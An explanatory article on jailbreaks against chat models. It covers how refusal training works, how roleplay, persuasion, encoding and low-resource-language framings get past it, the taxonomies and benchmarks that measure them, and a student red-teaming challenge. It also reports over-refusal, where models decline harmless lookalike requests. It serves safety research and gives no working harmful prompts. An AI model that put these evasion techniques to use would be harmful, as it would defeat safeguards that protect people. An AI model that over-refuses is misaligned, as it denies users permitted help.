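# Adversarially framed harmful prompts: why roleplay and obfuscation defeat refusal training

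## What refusal training does and what an adversarial framing adds

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or stalking a former partner, and to answer the rest. Researchers call this refusal training. It usually works when a person asks for the harmful thing directly, but it fails more often when the person puts the same request inside a story, gives the model a character to play, or disguises the wording.

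A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, defines jailbreaks in much the same way, as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training". What the training rewards helps explain why a change of wording matters so much.

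### How developers make a chat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pretraining, which produces a general "base model", and post-training, which refines that model for a particular use.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text. It assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is harmful. The model lowers it by continuing a chemistry manual, a crime novel or a forum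 quarrel the way the original author did.

A base model is fluent but makes a poor assistant because it treats an instruction as text to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). For example, it may follow a question with another question, because questions often come one after another in its training text (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026).

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example conversations where an assistant responds well to a user's request. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the penalty is the same as in pretraining and only the text has changed, so the model now lowers its penalty by giving high probability to the words of the demonstration answer. Refusal training usually begins at this stage. Some of the conversations pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and training on them makes refusal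 wording a likely continuation of similar requests.

Demonstrations are limited because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to write a single correct answer for a quality such as harmlessness and easier to ask people which of two answers is better. Human or AI evaluators make many such comparisons, and developers use them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers the evaluators would prefer. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization.

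In reinforcement learning, typically the last stage of training, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical proof holds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its scoring for harmful requests. Earlier models earned reward for refusing when they should, which was close to a yes-or-no test of the decision to refuse or answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the content of the answer by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for how helpful it is and one for how well it keeps to the safety policy. A very useful answer with a severe violation might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that points to a safe alternative might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both schemes are refusal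 training in the broad sense, because both teach a model to decline harmful requests and answer the rest.

Post-training is small compared with the training that precedes it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the largest model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about nine, and refusals were one of several subjects it covered. Developers can also introduce safety earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes experiments that add safety material before fine-tuning, then test whether its effect survives fine-tuning on data with no safety examples.

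Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sum up the outcome as a model with three aims: to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to be safe. The same parameters serve all three. The model has no separate part that stores a list of forbidden requests, and a refusal is itself a piece of text that training has made likely after certain inputs. (Companies do often run separate filters around the model, but those are not part of refusal training.)

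### What a framing adds

Suppose a company trains a model never to reveal one family's plum cake recipe. The model can write out the recipe because it appeared in the pretraining text. The developers collect many direct requests for the recipe, pair each with a refusal, and add ordinary baking questions with their answers.

A plain harmful request states what the user wants with no surrounding story, role or disguise. Here, the user just asks for the family's recipe. An adversarial framing adds text to such a request or rewords it so that the model answers instead of refusing. If it succeeds, the model gives the same recipe, and any harm is the same as if it had answered the plain request.

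Roleplay framings give the model a character, a fictional scene or a professional role. A user might cast the model as the family's cook, or as an archivist cataloguing old recipes. The prompt often still asks for the recipe openly. Obfuscation disguises the request by encoding it, changing its language or style, putting it in metaphor, or splitting it into parts. The user might ask in a language the developers never thought of, or ask without mentioning a cake. A single prompt can combine roleplay and obfuscation.

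Wei and colleagues define this more formally. An attacker takes a prompt P that the model would refuse and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds only if the response is on topic for P. They also allow for an unclear outcome, in which the model misunderstands P′ or goes off topic. This outcome matters most for obfuscation, which can disguise a request so heavily that the model cannot understand it.

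People also use these framings in ordinary requests. A novelist might ask for a kitchen scene, or an archivist for help cataloguing recipes. A harmless request in the same form as an adversarially framed one is called a benign lookalike, and a model that refuses it is over-refusing.

### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt can be plain or framed, and harmful or harmless, which gives four kinds of prompt. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced this division in WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with responses for safety training. The paper calls framed prompts "adversarial".

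| Kind | Training items | Plum cake version | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A user asks for the family's recipe | Refuse |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | A user asks how the family's cake became famous | Answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A user asks for a story in which a character reads out the recipe | Refuse |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A user asks for a story in which the family eats the cake at a wedding | Answer |

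The researchers built the framed prompts by rewording the plain ones. They used the same kinds of rewording for harmful and harmless requests, so a framing in this data carries little information about whether the request is harmful. They paired each framed harmful prompt with the refusal from its plain original. They also chose plain harmless prompts that share keywords or sensitive subjects with harmful ones.

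A model can handle the plain prompts correctly with a crude rule, such as refusing direct questions about the recipe and answering everything else. With this rule, it gets both plain examples in the table right, but it also writes both stories and so reveals the recipe. If it also refuses any story about this family and its cake, it protects the recipe but turns away the novelist with a wedding scene. To get all four examples right, the model has to respond to what its answer would contain, regardless of how the request is framed.

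Ettinger and colleagues tested many open models besides their own, and their results show both failures. Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave safe responses to 87.9% of HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts without added jailbreaks. It scored 94.0% on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. Yet it refused only 22.6% of the framed harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, refused 99.6% of those framed prompts but answered only 5.7% of the benign prompts that resemble them. This over-refusal would have been hard to predict from its scores of 99.7% on HarmBench and 87.9% on XSTest.

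The same source shows that the plain and framed scores moved in opposite directions within a single training run. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct refused 83.5% of framed harmful prompts and answered 86.9% of the lookalikes. After preference training, it answered 99.6% of the lookalikes but refused only 51.5% of the framed harmful prompts, and reinforcement learning raised that refusal rate only to 60.5%. Its HarmBench score rose at each step, from 90.5% to 93.9% to 96.0%, so a developer who tracked only HarmBench would have missed the drop in refusals of framed prompts.

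Tests that use plain requests reveal less and less about the newest commercial models. OpenAI added harder tests built from difficult real conversations because its older standard tests had become "relatively saturated". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, covers single-message requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site, those figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Still, Anthropic's reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5, to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. They had noted a similar weakness to fiction and roleplay in Claude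 Opus 5.

### Measuring the difference a framing makes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that receive a harmful answer. A specified judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the measurement into parts. A tester starts with a set of base prompts, which are plain harmful requests, and transforms each one. The model responds, and the judge compares the response with the original request and scores it 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the average of these scores. Leaving a prompt unchanged counts as a transformation, so the same procedure also gives a rate for plain requests.

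The plain-framed gap is the attack success rate on framed requests minus the rate on the same requests in plain form. If a model answers 4 of 100 harmful requests when they are plain and 40 when they are framed, the rates are 4% and 40%, and the gap is 36 percentage points. At least 36 of the requests must have gone from refused to answered, because at most 4 of the 40 were also answered when plain.

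*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same quantity from safe responses and calls it the Resilience Gap. In the invented test, it would be 96% minus 60%, again 36 points. The paper's own test applied eleven known jailbreak techniques to 264 plain "seed prompts" and ran the original and transformed prompts on eight open-weight systems (models whose parameters anyone can download). Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. This average over eleven techniques probably understates the danger from someone who can pick the most effective one.

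Three of the eight systems had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may be robust or may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, or that the judge may have erred. The systems may also have refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, whatever they asked for. This would be the same failure as K2-V2's, and the gap alone cannot reveal it because the gap is calculated only from harmful prompts. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the model also answers benign prompts that look like jailbreaks.

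Other gaps come from how a test is run. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities, some counting a single try and others the best of many. Suppose a model answers any harmful request with a probability of 4% on each independent try, and the framing has no effect. A tester who sends each plain request once will measure about 4%. If the tester sends each framed request ten times and counts one success as enough, the rate will be about 34%, a gap of 30 points that the framing did not cause. The judge can also add to the gap if it wrongly labels responses as unsafe more often when they are stories than when they are direct answers. Maple and colleagues found that their model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. A fair comparison therefore uses the same requests, judge and number of tries with and without the framing.

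### The claim and five explanations

Results like Qwen's suggest, but don't establish, that framed prompts are the hardest case for refusal training, the one where a model that otherwise refuses reliably is most likely to fail. The claim requires a gap between plain and framed requests, but even with that gap, something else, such as a long conversation that gradually turns harmful, might be harder still.

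There are five main explanations for why adversarial framings work. Refusal training may cover too few ways of asking, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Roleplay may make refusal conflict with the model's other aims, such as following instructions and staying in character, which they call competing objectives. The model may detect the harm but fail to refuse. It may treat a user's text as if it had the developer's authority. The same confusion about who is speaking occurs in prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions. Finally, the text may not show what the user intends, since a novelist and someone who wants a harmful recipe can send the same words.

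## How researchers classify adversarial framings

The five explanations concern different framings. To test them, researchers must first decide which prompts use the same kind of framing, but they have no agreed way to do this. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 schemes for classifying jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that no two divided the attacks the same way.

### Four properties to sort by

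Much of the disagreement arises because researchers sort prompts by different properties: their surface form, the harm requested, how they were produced, or how they get past refusal.

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), Rao, Vashistha and colleagues sort adversarial prompts by form, using the levels at which linguists describe language: spelling, word choice, grammar, meaning and use in context. They label the intended harm separately because one technique can serve many harms, and vice versa.

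Developers can sort prompts by harm to see which policies are failing. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), for example, assign prompts to 14 kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing. These labels don't show how a prompt got past refusal, because a request for a phishing email gets the same label whether the user asks plainly or puts the request in a film script.

Other researchers classify prompts by how they are produced. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy from 17 attacks that separates prompts people write from prompts a program finds by automated search. This distinction helps estimate how much effort an attacker would need to make more of them.

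Researchers use "mechanism" to mean either what a prompt does, such as assigning a role or hiding the request, or the flaw in training that the prompt exploits. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the second meaning. It takes the two causes of failure that Wei and colleagues proposed and adds a lack of robustness, where training included too few examples of some harmful requests for the model to keep refusing them when the wording changes slightly. A reader can usually see what a prompt does from its text, but a label that names a training flaw is a hypothesis about the model, and nobody can confirm it from the prompt alone.

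Four research teams could classify the same prompt differently and all be correct. Suppose a prompt casts the model as the plum cake family's archivist and asks for the recipe, with several letters in the request swapped for lookalikes, and a program found that spelling by trying thousands of variants. The teams could classify the prompt as a spelling attack based on its form, as automated based on how it was produced, as a disclosure of private information based on its harm, or as both roleplay and obfuscation based on what it does.

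### From prompt collections to taxonomies

The early classifications grew out of prompts that people were sharing online. Shen and colleagues named *Do Anything Now* (2023) after the persona in one widely copied family of prompts. The paper analyzed about 6,000 samples and identified tactics that users combined, according to Hossain and colleagues. *Don't Listen to Me* (2024), by Yu and colleagues, grouped 448 handwritten prompts into ten patterns and five categories, including role play, disguised intent and structured response. These categories already mix the properties above, since disguised intent concerns the user's purpose and structured response concerns the form of the answer.

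Also in 2024, the WildTeaming project, which produced the WildJailbreak training set, mined real conversations between users and chatbots and sorted the tactics it found into about 5,700 clusters. This is compatible with Yu's ten patterns, because the number of clusters depends on how similar two tactics must be to count as one, and a pattern such as role play can contain hundreds of small variations.

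All these collections show what people tried and thought worth sharing, so they are a poor guide to what would work. Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead based their taxonomy on the ways people influence one another. It lists 40 persuasion techniques grouped into 13 broader strategies, including appeals to evidence, authority and emotion. It covers only persuasion, but it includes techniques that a collection of popular prompts could easily miss.

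### Seven families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) combines these and other schemes into one three-level taxonomy. The top level has seven families, each defined by the main way its prompts get around safety training.

| Family | What the prompt does | Plum cake version |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, a story or a respectable setting | Casting the model as the family's cook |
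| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or an unrestricted mode | Claiming that the chat is in a mode reserved for the family |
| Persuasion | Gives the model reasons or pressure to comply | Pleading that a grandmother's last birthday depends on the cake |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated or distracting task | Hiding the request inside a long catering calculation |
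| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes how the request looks on the page | Asking in a rare language or with misspelled words |
| Conflicting goals | Adds an instruction that clashes with refusing | Forbidding the model to decline any baking question |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with misleading material | Moving from ordinary baking questions toward the recipe over several messages |

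Some categories include more than their names suggest. Impersonation includes requests with no character in them, such as those presented as academic research or a controlled experiment. Privilege escalation includes writing in capitals, because this can look like a command from someone in authority. Giarrusso and colleagues condense Zeng's persuasion strategies and other work into six types, including simply repeating the request. Obfuscation includes readable paraphrases as well as codes and foreign scripts.

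Data poisoning usually means corrupting the data that a model trains on. In this taxonomy, the attacker corrupts only the conversation, after training has ended, for instance with false premises or many examples of an assistant complying. The term "cognitive overload" is meant to explain why a prompt works, on the theory that a complicated task draws the model's attention away from safety. But the researchers apply the term by reading the prompt and don't measure what happens inside the model.

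### The red-teaming challenge in Rome

Giarrusso and colleagues studied which techniques people choose and how often they work by running a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The participants, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, each had a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B-instruct-v1.0, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They wrote mostly in Italian.

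Students attempted nine tasks in three areas. In the first, they tried to draw out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information from the model. In the second, they tried to make it give physically harmful information, give other harmful information or state falsehoods. In the third, they tried to break rules in the system prompt by bypassing an arbitrary restriction, getting the model to reveal a secret word or extracting part of the prompt.

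The challenge produced 1,364 conversations with about three attacking messages each, and the attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%). The researchers labeled each conversation by hand with every technique they found in it. They also used the labels "no technique" for direct requests and "automatic attacks" for conversations that relied mainly on trigger text that earlier studies had found by automated search.

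| Label | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
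| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation was the most common family, appearing in about half of the conversations. Data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven families and obfuscation had the lowest. Most of the differences in success rate are small for samples of this size, and chance could easily account for the two-point gap between data poisoning and impersonation.

Conversations with at least one technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, more than twice the rate for direct requests. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same requests with and without a technique, because the students didn't try each request both ways. They may have used techniques more often on the easier tasks, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. For example, attempts to bypass the arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time. Just over half of all successes came from the three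 tasks about the system prompt, which test whether a model follows the operator's rules more than whether it refuses harmful requests.

Obfuscation also ranks last partly because of how the researchers classified some conversations. The taxonomy puts trigger text in the obfuscation family, but the researchers moved conversations that relied mainly on ready-made triggers to "automatic attacks", a label based on how the attack was produced. If they had left all 51 in the obfuscation family, and none was already counted there, its success rate would have been 25 out of 190, or 13.2%, moving it from seventh place to fourth.

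### A model judge with and without the taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy helps a model recognize jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 the user's messages from each of the 91 successful conversations that didn't involve the system prompt and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognized 60 of the 91 (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 conversations that it had missed without it and missed 2 that it had caught, a split that would rarely occur by chance alone.

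But every conversation in this test was a jailbreak, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize attacks, or it may have made the model more likely to flag stories, roles and urgent pleas in general. The test included no harmless conversations that resemble jailbreaks, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

GPT-5 did much worse when it had to name the techniques that worked. Recall is the share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 also found. With the taxonomy, its average recall rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for the seven families and from 0.14 to 0.20 at the next level down.

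### A taxonomy for benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, wanted categories for designing jailbreak benchmarks. In February 2026 it published its method in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue there that a benchmark's designers should settle the taxonomy before choosing any prompts.

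According to MLCommons, a team testing a model usually gathers known jailbreaks, groups them under informal labels and reports an overall success rate. Another team's "roleplay" or "encoding" prompts may be quite different, so "different organizations evaluate different implicit attack sets". Well-known styles such as roleplay also tend to crowd out less visible ones. If scores improve on a later version of a test, nobody can tell whether the model got safer or the mix of prompts changed.

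A model's measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the mix of framings in the test. Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests framed as roleplay and 10% of encoded ones. A test with 80% roleplay and 20% encoded requests gives an attack success rate of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%. With the proportions reversed, the rate is 16%, so a developer could report that it had halved without changing the model.

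To prevent this, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues set six requirements for their taxonomy. It covers only single-prompt attacks and sorts them by how the prompt manipulates the model. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, and each branch divides by a single rule. Every category must have prompts that a tester can run, and together the categories must cover the major kinds of attack. The researchers drafted a tree of categories, then placed attacks from papers and practitioners' collections in it. They split, merged or redefined categories until every attack had one place.

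The resulting taxonomy has four families, each with two main branches:

- Perturbation changes the wording but keeps the meaning. One branch covers edits that a person makes to a particular prompt, such as misspellings and paraphrases, and the other covers reusable changes that work on many prompts.
- Encoding abuse changes how the text is represented, through special characters or through wrappers such as data formats.
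- Overt carriers state the manipulation openly, either as a direct order to ignore the rules or as a roleplay or template.
- Composition and ordering relies on arrangement, such as a harmless context around a harmful core, or fragments for the model to put together.

This taxonomy groups the plum cake requests differently from the Rome taxonomy. Casting the model as the family's cook and claiming a special mode are both overt carriers here, but they belong to separate families in the Rome taxonomy. Presenting the request as academic research is in the same family as the cook in the Rome taxonomy, but here it falls under composition and ordering. The misspelled request is a perturbation. The request in a rare language has no place because this version leaves out multilingual attacks. The plea about the grandmother's birthday has no obvious place either, though a tester might treat it as a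 kind of context.

The perturbation family also shows how hard it is to sort prompts by a single property. Its categories are supposed to depend only on what a reader can observe in the prompt, but the researchers describe the reusable changes as products of automated rewriting or long probing campaigns, and the others as manual edits. Two identical paraphrases could therefore end up in different branches if a person wrote one and a program generated the other.

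In October 2026, Maple and colleagues used the taxonomy in the benchmark described earlier, with at least one attack from each of the eight branches. The two branches with the highest average success rates were wrappers and "roleplay and templates". The Rome taxonomy classifies wrappers such as data formats as obfuscation, the family with the lowest success rate in that study. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results needn't agree. Still, a single success rate for obfuscation can hide one technique that works well among several that don't.

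### Prompts with several labels

Prompts that combine techniques are the main difficulty for all these schemes. Most of the Rome conversations received several labels, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations. Role play appeared with other techniques in 331 conversations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, likewise describes jailbreaks as usually combining several simpler techniques.

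A successful conversation with several labels counts as a success for each family. Suppose persuasion has no effect, roleplay works 20% of the time, and every user who tries persuasion also uses roleplay. Persuasion will then show a 20% success rate. The Rome challenge table has this problem, so it can't show how much any family contributed.

Conversations with a single technique avoid the problem, but there are few of them. Gradual escalation, a form of data poisoning, succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations (33%) where students used it alone, well above the family's overall rate of 17.2%. However, 36 conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and the students chose their own tasks.

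MLCommons classifies attacks that combine mechanisms by the dominant one. This keeps the categories separate and the percentages easy to compare. But it also means the February taxonomy leaves out prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates, and these may be common in practice.

Peláez-González and colleagues instead have a fourth category, "mixed attacks", for attacks that exploit more than one weakness. *JailBound* (2026) has a similar category for hybrids. A mixed category gives every prompt a place, but it groups very different attacks together. Seven families allow 120 combinations of two or more, and readers could learn little about any one combination from a single success rate for the whole category.

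A controlled experiment would answer the question better than any labeling rule. Testers could send the same requests plain, with roleplay alone, with persuasion alone, and with both. If the success rates were 5%, 20%, 5% and 40%, persuasion would add nothing to a plain request but 20 percentage points to a roleplay. Labels can't reliably separate these effects when attackers choose their own prompts.

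### Attacks over several messages

The February taxonomy leaves out attacks spread over several messages, because they depend on what the model has said so far and on how the attacker adapts. Leaving them out makes testing easier to control, but many of the Rome conversations used this approach.

Including attacks that span several messages creates a different problem, because the categories can overlap. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, has a category for gradual escalation alongside others for roleplay, obfuscation, output format and pressure. The escalation category holds 5,796 items, while the obfuscation and encoding category holds 34. Escalation describes how an attack develops over time, so it can apply to almost any long conversation, whatever other techniques the attacker uses. A user who slowly builds a story about the family's cook is both escalating and using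 roleplay. Recording the number of messages separately from the technique would keep both facts.

### Agreement between labelers

A category is useful for measurement only if different people apply it in the same way. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues therefore require independent annotators to reach the same result for the same prompt. Their rule of one category per prompt removes some disagreements, but annotators still have to judge which mechanism is dominant. For the archivist prompt with altered letters, one annotator might reasonably choose the role and another the spelling.

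Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. Impersonation appeared in about half of the Rome conversations, so two annotators who assigned that label by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If two annotators agreed on 80% of conversations, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

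Giarrusso and colleagues report no measure of agreement, such as kappa, for their labels. This makes GPT-5's low recall harder to interpret, because two people labeling the same prompts might also have disagreed often. The October benchmark reports agreement between human raters, but those raters judged whether responses were harmful, not which category a prompt belonged to.

### Framings that fit nowhere

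Any taxonomy based on known attacks will eventually fail to cover a new one. When this happens, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues first try to sharpen the existing definitions. If that fails, they describe what is new about the attack, look for others that work the same way, and test a new branch by sorting all the attacks again. They keep the branch only if it helps explain how prompts manipulate the model. Existing categories should keep their meaning so that results from different years remain comparable.

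The February taxonomy paper gives the hypothetical example of a new branch for attacks that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Giarrusso and colleagues already had a category for very long prompts of this kind, under cognitive overload. A tester who relied only on the February taxonomy could have mistaken a known technique for a new one or left it out of the test.

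## First explanation: refusal training covers too few ways of asking

Like a taxonomy of known attacks, refusal training is built from examples, and people keep finding ways of asking that the examples leave out. Wei and colleagues describe a failure they call mismatched generalization, in which pretraining has taught a model to understand far more languages, encodings and styles than its refusal examples contain. The model can therefore understand and carry out a disguised request without recognizing that it should refuse.

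### From training data to a failed refusal

Suppose the developers protecting the plum cake recipe collect 10,000 refusal examples, nearly all in everyday English prose. The model has already been pretrained on text that includes recipes in many languages, verse, puzzles and computer files. Fine-tuning also teaches it to follow instructions. This skill carries over easily to forms that the demonstrations lack, because the model learned in pretraining that a question in Portuguese means much the same as its English translation.

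Refusal may not carry over as well. A rule of refusing only direct questions about the recipe fits all 10,000 examples, so the training data doesn't favor a broader rule. If the model learns the narrow rule, it will answer a question asked in code, because the rule doesn't cover that question and the model can still read the code and follow instructions.

This explanation leads to two testable predictions. A disguise should fail against a model that can't read it. If a model can read the disguise but still answers the harmful request, training on refusal examples in the same disguise should help much more than training on the same examples in plain text.

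### A test with an invented code

Ordinary jailbreak tests can't check these predictions well, because outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* by teaching models a code themselves. In the main version, they replaced each letter of the alphabet with another.

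They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that couldn't read the code. It got no encoded test questions right and gave no harmful answers to encoded requests. They then trained it on harmless encoded material, such as mathematics problems and general instructions. Afterwards, it solved 64.3% of encoded grade-school mathematics problems, close to its 67.0% on plain ones. It gave harmful answers to 1.7% of plain harmful requests and 40.3% of encoded ones. The training had taught the model to read the code but not to refuse harmful requests written in it.

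The low rate of harmful answers to plain requests and a further experiment both suggest that the extra training did not simply wear away the model's refusals. In that experiment, Li and colleagues added refusal examples to the training material. When the examples were in plain English, the model still gave harmful answers to 38.3% of encoded requests. When the same examples were in the code, the rate fell to 8.3%, and the model's scores on harmless tasks barely changed.

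Another variation had the model write out the decoded request before answering. This cut the harmful rate from 40.3% to 14.3% without any encoded refusal examples. Once the request was written in plain English, the refusals the model had already learned often took effect.

These results are the clearest evidence for mismatched generalization, though they come from an artificial setting. The model learned the code after its refusal training, whereas a commercial model usually learns codes during pretraining and so has a chance to connect them with refusal later. About half of the model's responses to encoded harmful requests were also too unclear to classify as compliance or refusal. But the effect doesn't depend on retraining. When the researchers instead put harmless encoded examples in the prompt, harmful answers rose from 1% to 11% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 28% for Anthropic's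 Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why a more capable model can be easier to fool

Disguising a harmful request works only if the model can still understand it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, on 32 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and unclear responses to 91%, mostly because it couldn't follow encoded instructions. The more capable GPT-4 could follow them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes a simple letter-shifting code from its results because none of the later open models it tested could decode it.

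A little arithmetic shows how the danger can rise and then fall. Let r be the probability that a model can read a disguised request, and q the probability that it refuses a request it has read. The probability of a harmful answer is then r × (1 − q). The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Reads the disguise (r) | Refuses if it reads it (q) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
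| More capable | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| More capable, with better refusal training | 90% | 97% | 2.7% |

The first and last models have almost the same attack success rate for opposite reasons. A tester can tell them apart by sending harmless requests in the same disguise, which the weak model will fail to answer.

Li and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they randomly deleted symbols from encoded requests. They used a version of Llama that had also learned from some harmful encoded examples, so its rates were higher throughout. With 5% of symbols deleted, it solved 62.0% of the mathematics problems and gave harmful answers to 64.3% of harmful requests. With 40% deleted, both figures fell to around 1%. When they inserted extra symbols instead, the model solved no mathematics problems at the highest level of insertion but still gave harmful answers to 36.0% of harmful requests,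 probably because it needed only the gist of a request to respond to it.

Many recent models catch simple encodings. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of the encoded harmful requests in Li's study and answered 70% with a refusal in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals, which the researchers attribute to filtering by the provider. A model that reasons before it answers may also write out the decoded request, which would help for the same reason it helped Llama.

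Some of this protection may be over-refusal, in which the system declines any encoded prompt. A separate filter can likewise catch harmful encoded prompts either by decoding them or by blocking all encoded text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and neither blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts written in ciphers. Wei and colleagues had warned of this in 2023, arguing that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

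### What a disguise hides

Simple codes are only one kind of obfuscation, and a model that catches them may still miss other kinds. Wei and colleagues sort disguises by how much of the text they change, from single characters to words to the whole prompt. Sorting them by what they hide is also useful, because this determines the abilities a model needs to see through them.

| What it hides | Plum cake version | What the model must do |
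|---|---|---|
| Words | The word "recipe" is misspelled, encoded or replaced by a synonym | Recover the word |
| Language | The whole request is in a language with few refusal examples | Understand the language |
| Style | The request is a poem or an anxious letter | Separate the request from its manner |
| Goal | A fable describes the cake's making, and the user asks what the fable means | Work out what a useful answer would contain |

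The attacks in the later rows are harder to defend against by adding training examples. A developer can list common encodings and the world's larger languages, but not every possible style, and an attacker can hide a harmful goal in almost any text that calls for interpretation.

The choice of language gives the simplest evidence from outside the laboratory, because people use different languages without meaning to disguise anything. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that harmful English prompts got past one widely used model's safeguards under 1% of the time, but 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The rates were much lower for languages with more text. Deng and colleagues reported in 2024 that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times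 as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user had no adversarial aim.

The problem persists. The benchmark *LSR* (2026) tests models on harmful requests in four West African languages, worded as a native speaker might word them. Models refused about 90% of the matching requests in English but only 35% to 55% in those languages.

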